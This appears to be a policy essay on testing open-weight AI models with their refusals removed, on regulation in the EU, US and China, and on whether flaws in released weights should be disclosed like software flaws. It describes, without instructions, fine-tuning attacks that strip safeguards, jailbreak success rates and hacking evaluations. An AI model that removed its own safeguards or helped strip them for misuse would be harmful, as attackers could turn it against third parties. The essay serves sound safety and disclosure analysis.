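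Outside research supports the claim of improvement. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks through the model's input succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. The improvement was uneven, and attacks seeking misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 had also been easier to attack than Gemma 2, so a developer can't assume that a new generation is at least as safe as the last. These attacks didn't change the models' weights, so the results don't show how well the models resist tampering.

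Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has no safety section. It mentions refusals only in a footnote about rival models. On a coding test that included security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks, while Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback. The card gives no such figures for Moonshot AI's own model, but it may not be the company's full account, because a technical report was also published with the weights.

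Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. They found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. According to TechInformed, it also failed all 41 tasks that required running arbitrary code inside the engine behind the Chrome browser, while the strongest models completed an average of 20. The agencies had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which made the comparison fairer than most. But they could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, which made its overall score less certain.

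The agencies also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed the hacking results very little. It might have mattered more in biology, which this evaluation did not cover. Moonshot AI had already promised in its announcement post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July. It released them after the agencies' finding, with no visible change of plan.

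Z.ai published more about dangerous abilities than Google or Moonshot AI. On the GLM-5.3 model card, the company writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Given six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 exploit-building tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. The card has no results on how well the model's refusals hold up or how it behaves without them. It also omits findings from the two weeks of testing that delayed the release of the weights.

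### "Not reported" and "not done"

A model card may leave out tests that the developer ran. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly assessed its models in secret. Other developers may have shared results with a government or kept them for internal use.

A developer's silence about a test is still some evidence, and it is stronger evidence when the test is easy to run. A study like OpenAI's, with specialist training in biology and hacking, takes a skilled team and a lot of computing power, so many developers probably have not done one. Removing refusals takes very little effort by comparison. A company that trained a leading model could do it in a few days at most, and could report the result in one row of a table that already has dozens. If it has not reported a result, it either did not run the test or chose not to publish.

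The difference matters less to people deciding whether to rely on a model, because they can't use a result they have never seen. Outsiders can run the test themselves once the weights are public, but Casper and colleagues point out that some major developers of open models do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

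### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published joint advice on releasing the most capable open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a necessary step" for a developer to fine-tune its own model for harm and measure the worst it can do before releasing the weights. This goes further than the test in DeepSeek's December policy, which appears to require only switching off the filters.

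Tse and colleagues reason that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. They divide potential users into four groups:

- Ordinary users run the model as it is and rely on published jailbreaks.
- Skilled developers fine-tune it on a single machine with free tools.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build it into larger systems.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the original developer.

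A developer that releases weights cannot choose which of these groups use the model. The groups also help one another, since a professional team can remove a model's refusals and post the result for ordinary users. Tse and colleagues conclude that a level of ability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

The framework sorts releases into zones. A model belongs in the green zone, and can be released in full, if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and any versions that people might make from it, including uncensored ones. The developer restricts access or opens it in stages in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone. A developer can't place a model in the green zone without knowing how altered versions behave, so the worst-case test helps to decide the zone.

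Tse and colleagues want the analysis to cover fine-tuning and many other techniques, such as editing the weights, deleting parts of the model, compressing it, merging it with others and using it to train a new one. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covered only fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to test again after any important change, such as giving the model new tools.

They are too optimistic when they write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract. These tests can show that a model is capable of at least a certain amount of harm, but a better attack might succeed where they failed, as the later progress of open models in hacking suggests.

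The framework also leaves developers a lot of discretion. It sets no numerical limits and relies on an overall judgement, which includes how well society could absorb the harm. A company that wants to release a model can judge this optimistically. Models well below the frontier need only a "simplified evaluation", and it is unclear whether this would include removing their refusals.

None of this advice is binding, even on Z.ai. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, though the model's card reports no worst-case test. Z.ai released the model three months before the advice came out, so it was not ignoring its own advice. Its next major model will better show whether Z.ai follows the advice.

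### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to making such tests compulsory. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A free and open licence exempts a model's provider from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

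The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, although Tse and colleagues describe the Code as regulation. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Code has no special test for open weights, but two of its general provisions in effect create one. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the techniques for this. They also agree to use safeguards that are robust enough under attack, given how they distribute the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so it is hard to see how a signatory could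 satisfy either provision by testing an open model only with its refusals in place.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator can be found.

Regulators see much more of the results than the public does. A signatory gives its general safety framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. By the time it puts a model on the market, it normally also provides a report on that model, including the risk assessment results and the reasons for going ahead. It has to publish summaries of these documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

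The AI Office may therefore hold test results that never appear on a model card. When a company has signed the Code, a lack of published results is weaker evidence that it did no testing. Users still can't see the unpublished results, and outside researchers can't check them for mistakes. Small open models may also fall below the level at which the systemic-risk duties begin.

People who modify a model can have duties too. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's rules treat someone who modifies a model as its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that retrains a leading open model for hacking might qualify as a provider. Enforcing the rules against an anonymous account that reposts models stripped of their safeguards would be much harder.

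### Rules in the United States and China

American rules on testing open models were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. Forkast reported that Executive Order 14409 set a 1 August deadline for a White House framework. Two weeks after the deadline, Axios wrote that the Trump administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

California had already passed a law in 2025, SB 53, that required large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they released a new model, and to disclose how far outsiders had taken part. These requirements affect whether the public learns of a test, but the law left the choice of tests largely to the developers and did not specifically require them to remove a model's refusals.

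Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter rule in July 2026, under which governments would require tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei opposes banning open models and argues that testing should settle whether they are more dangerous. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if the tests slowed down its open competitors, but the tests would also apply to its own models. The proposal does not specify whether testers should remove a model's refusals. If they left the refusals in place, an open model could pass, and someone could make it dangerous by removing them a few hours after release.

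China's binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. The rules cover services offered to people in China, so a company can presumably satisfy them with its filters switched on. Newer guidance from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, addresses open models. As Tse and colleagues describe it, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and list prohibited uses. This advice would not require a developer to attack its own model.

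Google, by contrast, has loosened its restrictions on use. VentureBeat reports that Gemma 4's licence has no clause against harmful use. This probably makes little practical difference, because people often drop such restrictions when they repost an altered model.

### Whether bad results stay unpublished

Developers normally decide whether to publish a test after seeing the result. Good results help justify a release, while bad ones can embarrass the company or delay a product. Published tests may therefore be more reassuring than the full set of tests developers have run.

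Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run 40 tests and 10 of them give worrying results. They publish 90% of the reassuring results and 20% of the worrying ones. Readers then see 27 reassuring results and 2 worrying ones, so about 7% of the published results are worrying, although the true share is 25%. In general:

share of published results that are worrying = *b* × *p* ÷ (*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × *q*)

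Here *b* is the true share of worrying results, *p* is the chance that a developer publishes a worrying result, and *q* is the chance that it publishes a reassuring one. If *p* and *q* are equal, the published share of worrying results equals *b*, even if developers publish few results. The published share is biased when *p* and *q* differ, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the difference is.

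No developer appears to have published a test of a model with its safeguards removed and then withheld the weights because of the result. Z.ai came closest to such a public decision when it delayed GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before.

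The delay was a real response to a worrying finding about the model's abilities, and Z.ai published the scores behind it. But the delay lasted only two weeks, and the scores were also good advertising. Z.ai did not publish results that could have embarrassed it, such as how often simple attacks got past the safeguards. Anthropic published those a month later. According to eWeek, Z.ai's "Security Disclosure Ledger" lists 2,436 flaws that its models found in other people's software, across 269 open-source projects.

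Moonshot AI's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better example of a developer weakening a model before a planned release and publishing the effect. But the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, which may have made the weakening easier to accept.

Companies also withhold weights for reasons unrelated to danger. VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that Alibaba had begun to pull back from fully open releases of its latest Qwen models. The article did not link the change to safety. A developer's decision to withhold weights therefore doesn't prove that it tested the model and found it dangerous.

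There is no published case of a test stopping a release, but this has several innocent explanations. Few open models before 2026 were capable enough for an honest test to produce an alarming result. A developer that gets one can retrain the model and test it again, in which case the public sees only the final version. It may also keep a bad result secret because announcing that a model is unusually helpful for making weapons could encourage somebody to steal it. And a company that cancels a release has no model card to publish, so the test that stopped it may go unreported.

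These explanations are equally consistent with companies being careful, running weak tests, or ignoring the results of strong ones. As long as developers publish mainly results that supported a release, outsiders can't tell whether a different result would have changed the decision. They therefore have reason to put little weight on the number of models that have passed, though not to dismiss a particular test whose method and scores they can check.

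Before running a test, a developer could announce it and say what result would stop the release. This would remove much of the doubt without revealing anything about the method. If no result followed, people would at least know to ask for one. The EU's arrangement does not fully solve this problem, because the report to the AI Office is due when a model goes on the market. A company that abandons a release after a bad test may never have to write one.

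## Whether a flaw in released weights should be disclosed like a software flaw

A laboratory that learns how to remove the safeguards from an open model has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. People who find flaws in software have faced the same decision for about thirty years. They usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing once it is fixed or a deadline passes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how AI researchers borrowed from this tradition. For example, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". But the tradition assumes that somebody can repair the flaw, and a developer cannot repair copies of a model that other people have already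 downloaded.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets unusually exact rules:

1. Project Zero privately sends a technical description of the flaw to the company or open-source project responsible for the software.
2. Soon afterwards, it announces who received the report, for which product and on what date, but gives no details.
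3. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users. Project Zero keeps the details secret in the meantime, a period known as an embargo.
4. On day 90, Project Zero publishes the details, even if the vendor has not fixed the flaw.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows, for example, that the team reported a flaw in part of macOS to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Apple's customers can see that a report exists, but attackers learn almost nothing they could use.

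The wait is only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and Project Zero publishes at once if somebody else has made the details public. It rarely grants extensions, with five exceptions in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of processor flaws that it published after 216 days. Hardware generally takes longer to fix. The Dutch government guidance *Preparing a CVD policy*, from NCSC-NL, gives 60 days as a common period for software and up to six months for hardware.

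For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team uses the term "coordinated disclosure" only for that earlier arrangement. Deadlines worked better, and by July 2025 vendors had met a 90-day deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws subject to one.

Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors that met its deadline another 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero dropped this period because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Language models also make attackers more likely to find the same flaw independently, so the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

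### Which steps survive a download

| Step | Software | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The vendor can act before the details are public | Still works |
| Embargo | The vendor writes a fix | Gives time to improve the next model and add filters to hosted services |
| Fix | An update replaces the flawed version | Fails for copies whose owners don't want it |
| Publication | Users learn why they should update, and researchers study the flaw | Users can add filters or change models, but attackers can use the details on old copies |

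The fix fails largely because people who want to misuse a model have their own copies and prefer them without working safeguards. The owner of a phone with a security flaw is the likely victim of an attack, so they have good reason to install the update. But the victims of a misused model, such as a company whose network is attacked, may never have used the model and have nothing to update.

It is also harder to tell when a developer has fixed a model, because a retrained model may refuse a request many times and then comply. A patch can remove a software flaw completely, but Project Zero still often had to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw was fixed, and its deadline no longer depends on that.

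### Who can still use a warning

A service that runs the model can add a filter or stop offering the model. A hosting site can take down altered copies. Companies with products built on the model can retest them, and other developers can check whether their own models have the same weakness.

Software has similar supply chains. Willis (2025) explains that the maker of a chip driver may finish a fix long before phone manufacturers include it in their products. Project Zero began its early public notices partly to alert those manufacturers. A similar notice could help companies that use an open model if a researcher found, say, a way past a filter that many of them rely on. It would be little help to announce that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, because anyone who follows the subject already knows that.

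Privately sending details of a flaw to everyone who builds on a popular model isn't practical, because they would soon leak. Project Zero normally refuses to share even its reports on software flaws with third parties, because it has seen such sharing increase leaks and slow patches. A researcher could reasonably warn the developer and a few large hosting services first, then disclose the flaw publicly.

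Even finding the right people to warn is difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow up a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields and covered different kinds of problem. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could have the same flaw.

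Their answer is a single free form with six required questions. It accepts reports of any flaw that could let an AI system violate a policy on safety or security, and can send each one to many developers, security agencies and databases. Hugging Face helped develop it. It would suit a case like Microsoft's fine-tuning attack, which affected six developers at once.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unfixed flaws could attract attackers, so their system doesn't store reports centrally and lets the person reporting decide who receives them. They leave to future work the flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning, although many open models inherit their weaknesses this way. The form would make warnings faster and more complete, but it would not force recipients to act or give developers a new way to repair downloaded copies.

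### The argument against publishing

The impossibility of recalling weights suggests a simple argument against publishing attacks on them:

1. Only the fix that follows can justify disclosing a flaw.
2. Nobody can fix weights that people have already downloaded.
3. Publishing a way to defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers.

If all three premises are true, publishing helps attackers and benefits no one else. Someone who wants to publish must therefore show that disclosure has other benefits, that a fix is still possible, or that attackers gain little.

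### Benefits other than a fix

Project Zero had published unfixed flaws 95 times by July 2025. If a vendor says it cannot or will not fix a flaw, the team makes its report public and treats the problem as an ordinary bug. Applied literally to open weights, this rule would allow almost any flaw to be published immediately, since the developer can never fix copies that have already been released.

Project Zero's reasons for the rule don't apply as easily to released weights. It argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, partly because a patch usually follows soon. Another reason is that each report typically covers only one piece of a working attack, and a group able to build the rest could probably have found another flaw anyway. But a method for removing a model's refusals can be the whole attack, and no patch will reach the copies already in circulation.

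Publication can still improve the next release. Thinking Machines would hardly have thought to test Inkling with its refusals removed without years of published attacks. But publication doesn't always lead to a better release, as the old jailbreak that still worked against DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows.

Lawmakers and companies that customise open models also need to be warned of such flaws. Regulators would have struggled to justify the fine-tuning provisions in the EU's Code of Practice if every laboratory had kept its results private.

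These benefits can justify disclosure even without a fix. But they come mostly from knowing that an attack works, how well it works and how much it costs, and they seldom require instructions for carrying it out.

### The Mifare Classic ruling

A Dutch court considered a similar question in 2008. Researchers at Radboud University, led by Bart Jacobs, had found serious weaknesses in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in door passes and transport cards, including London's Oyster card. Radboud University (2008) says it told the Dutch government and the chip's manufacturer, NXP, in confidence as soon as the researchers demonstrated the problem in March. The team held back the details, sent NXP its paper in June and planned to publish in October. In July, NXP asked the court to block publication.

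NXP argued that the paper on its Mifare chip would help criminals break into security systems and travel for free. The company could not send out a patch. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, NXP said that changing systems would take some customers months and others years. The seven months between the warning and publication were therefore too short for some customers.

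The judge let the university publish. Free expression protects scientific research, and a court may restrict it only if someone convincingly shows a pressing social need. The public had an interest in learning about the chip's defects so that people could act on the risks. The judge also found that the researchers had taken due care, and that any damage would come from NXP's defective chip rather than from the paper.

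The ruling supports publishing a flaw before everyone can repair it, but it was a preliminary decision on whether the law should forbid publication. Researchers may have a legal right to publish something they would do better to withhold. Transport companies could also use the information, because they could replace their cards and look for forged ones. The targets of a misused AI model can strengthen their own defences, but they cannot withdraw the model.

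The judge's point about blame applies well to outsiders such as Lermen and colleagues, who did not release Llama 2. It is a weaker defense for a developer that attacks its own model, because the developer is responsible for both the weights and the published attack.

It is hard to know how much secrecy would have achieved. Karsten Nohl had worked on breaking the chip's algorithm the year before, and in February the University of Virginia (2008) had announced that a team including one of its students had shown the weakness of the encryption on more than a billion smart cards. Publication did not end the chip's use either. Klinowski (2025), in *Mifare Classic cards security*, reports that it is still widely used around the world in hotels, car parks and public transport.

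New research could still do harm after the earlier publicity. *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity*, a 2009 paper that questions total disclosure for smart cards, describes a more practical attack on the same chip. Calling a product "already broken" can therefore hide a large difference between an attack that requires a specialist and one that a thief could carry out.

### An iPhone flaw that Apple could not patch

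On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack that worked on the startup code of every iPhone generation from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. As MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) explained, the code is read-only, so Apple could not fix it with a software update on the hundreds of millions of devices affected.

Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) reported that nobody could use checkm8 remotely, which protected most owners from strangers. Some owners wanted the exploit for themselves because it promised a permanent way to install software that Apple did not allow. In this respect, checkm8 resembles an attack on open weights more than the Mifare case does, since the person holding the product may welcome the flaw.

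Apple could leave the flaw out of later phones, and the old ones would gradually go out of use. Open models also go out of use, because attackers lose interest when better ones become available, so a flaw in the weights is permanent but becomes less important over time. However, a worried phone owner could end their own risk by buying a new phone, whereas a potential victim of a misused model has to wait for the attacker to switch models, probably to a more capable one.

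### Withholding a model as a fix

Nobody can fix the weights once people have downloaded them, but before release the developer has the only copies and can retrain the model, delay it or keep it closed. A tester with early access can report a problem privately, agree on an embargo and check the repair, as with software. Thinking Machines' proposal to widen access in stages would allow more time for this.

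A developer may still choose not to use the time before release to fix a flaw, as Moonshot AI apparently did after government testers examined Kimi K3. Withholding a model also deprives the public of its benefits. But a developer can have a reason not to make a fix even when one is available.

Because released weights cannot be recalled, developers have a stronger reason to test early than to keep results secret. If a developer withholds the weights because of a bad result, it can publish that result at little risk, since attackers have no copy to try the attack on. It would still need to be careful about publishing a method that also works on models already released.

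If the developer releases the model anyway, publishing the result at the same time lets users consider it before deciding whether to build on the model. If the developer waits months to publish, many users will already have committed to the model.

### What attackers already know

How much a publication helps attackers depends on what they could do without it. Free tools already remove refusals, so another paper showing that refusals can be removed from a new model gives attackers little extra help.

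Philosopher Nick Bostrom's work warns against taking this reply too far. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Three of the types he describes are relevant here:

- A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Training data that taught a model dangerous laboratory skills would be a similar case.
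- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Merely learning that something is possible can help a capable group decide to attempt it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially effective option among many, even if people could already have read about it.

Publishing a known method can still help attackers. They have many possible methods to choose from, and a respected laboratory's report that one works best saves them the work of finding it. The effect is probably small for refusal removal, since the tools are popular and easy to find, but it could be much larger for an obscure way of improving a model's biology skills.

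Bostrom also notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire by showing an adversary that it is valuable. He aims only to list the ways information can do harm, not to weigh them against its benefits, so a paper can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing. OpenAI made this kind of judgement about its gpt-oss study when it accepted that attackers might learn something from it.

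### Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with software

Shevlane and Dafoe try to weigh how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They ask whether each group would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether an effective defence exists, how many people would work on it, and how hard it would be to spread.

For software flaws, the answers to these questions favour disclosure. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and devices install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often different because its misuse exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a patch can't change that habit. Software that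 detects artificial voices might help, but it could require surveillance of ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't offer this as a complete rule for publication because they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

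Other researchers had drawn the opposite lesson from computer security. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a model called Grover to generate fake news, argued that defenders needed such a model to prepare and that attackers could easily build their own. Richard Socher of Salesforce compared open language models to the tools that security researchers use. Aaron Gokaslan, who had reproduced GPT-2 with another student, objected to OpenAI's delay of several months, since software researchers often waited only about a month.

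Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some attackers could build such models themselves, but point out that many others could not. Publication is most helpful to attackers who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. A state intelligence service may gain nothing from a paper that is very useful to a small criminal group.

Their argument applies to some attacks on open weights better than others. If an altered model helps somebody break into a computer, the victim's software can still be patched, even though the model can't. So evidence that open models have become good at hacking can lead to repairs. Biology is closer to their pessimistic case, because some pathogens have no vaccine and society cannot develop and distribute a new one as quickly as a software update.

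Software disclosure has become riskier since 2020 because AI can quickly turn a patch into an attack. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadlines to push vendors to repair flaws faster. A laboratory with no way to repair downloaded weights could not expect the same effect from a shorter deadline.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A rough formula shows how these considerations combine:

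extra misuse = added chance of success × attempts per year × harm per success × years of use

The added chance is how much publication increases the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attackers would succeed 90% of the time without a paper and 92% with it, the added chance is 0.02. "Years of use" is how long attackers can benefit from the publication. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

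| Invented case | Added chance | Attempts per year | Harm per success | Years of use | Extra misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, soon patched | 0.20 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| The same flaw, never patched | 0.20 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Known way to remove refusals from released weights | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| New way to raise dangerous ability in released weights | 0.20 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 300 |

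The patch cuts the extra misuse from 60 to 2 because it shortens the period of use from three years to about five weeks. Released weights get no such reduction, so the other terms matter more. The known way to remove refusals causes only a tenth as much harm as the unpatched software flaw, because most attempts would have succeeded anyway.

The new way to raise a model's ability does 50 times as much harm in total as the known way to remove refusals. Only a tenth as many people attempt it, since it takes more skill and money, but it adds ten times as much to the chance that an attempt succeeds. Those two differences cancel out, and each success does 50 times as much harm.

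Publishing an attack is worthwhile for security if it prevents more misuse than it adds. Suppose the developer's next model would otherwise lead to 100 units of misuse, and the developer responds to publication by reducing that by 10%. Preventing those 10 units would justify publishing the known method, which adds 6 units, but not the new method, which adds 300.

Independent discovery shortens the last term. If attackers would have found the method themselves after six months, publication gives them only a six-month advantage, and the extra misuse falls from 300 to 50. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should resist the temptation to discount the harm in the same way just because another laboratory would soon publish the method. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by pointing to the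 next one.

Nobody can measure most of these terms well, especially the chance and harm of a rare biological attack, so the formula is more useful for comparing kinds of publication than for deciding a close case. It also treats publication as a single act, although a laboratory can choose how much to reveal.

### How much to publish

| What the laboratory publishes | What it lets other people do | Which attackers gain most | Example |
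|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | Judge the risk and ask for better safeguards | Very few, unless the possibility itself is news | Thinking Machines on Inkling |
| General method | Understand the weakness and plan defences | Skilled groups that lacked the idea | Lermen and colleagues on Llama 2 |
| Full method | Look for mistakes and rebuild the test | Groups that can write their own code | Microsoft's fine-tuning attack |
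| Code | Run the same test on other models | People with some hardware but less skill | FAR.AI's toolkit |
| Altered weights | Study or use the altered model directly | People without the skill or money to train it | Stripped models on Hugging Face |

According to Out-Law, NXP made a similar distinction in the Mifare case, saying that using the chip's algorithm in an attack still took considerable expertise but that public attack software would make it easy. The researcher behind checkm8 released an exploit, not a finished tool, and 9to5Mac's *New ‘unpatchable’ iOS exploit could lead to permanent jailbreak* noted that turning it into a full jailbreak would take further work. Leaving that work to others only delays them, though, and they have plenty of time if nobody can patch the flaw.

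When a way to remove refusals is already known, there is a good case for routinely publishing the result, the cost and the general method, because users need this information and attackers gain little from it. Publishing code is harder to justify when no free tool already does the same job, but it lets outsiders test models whose developers report nothing.

A laboratory should be more cautious when it finds a new way to increase a model's dangerous capabilities. It can publish how dangerous the model became and how it compared with others, and show the method and data to outside reviewers under an agreement, as OpenAI did with METR. If even knowing that the method exists would help attackers, the laboratory should first tell the developers and government agencies that can act on it. It should also set a date for reconsidering this secrecy, because a developer can use the same reasons to hide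 an embarrassing result indefinitely.

Publishing altered weights is the hardest to justify because attackers can use them at once. Researchers who want to check a claim about refusals also don't usually need them, since they can make an altered copy from the public weights at modest cost.
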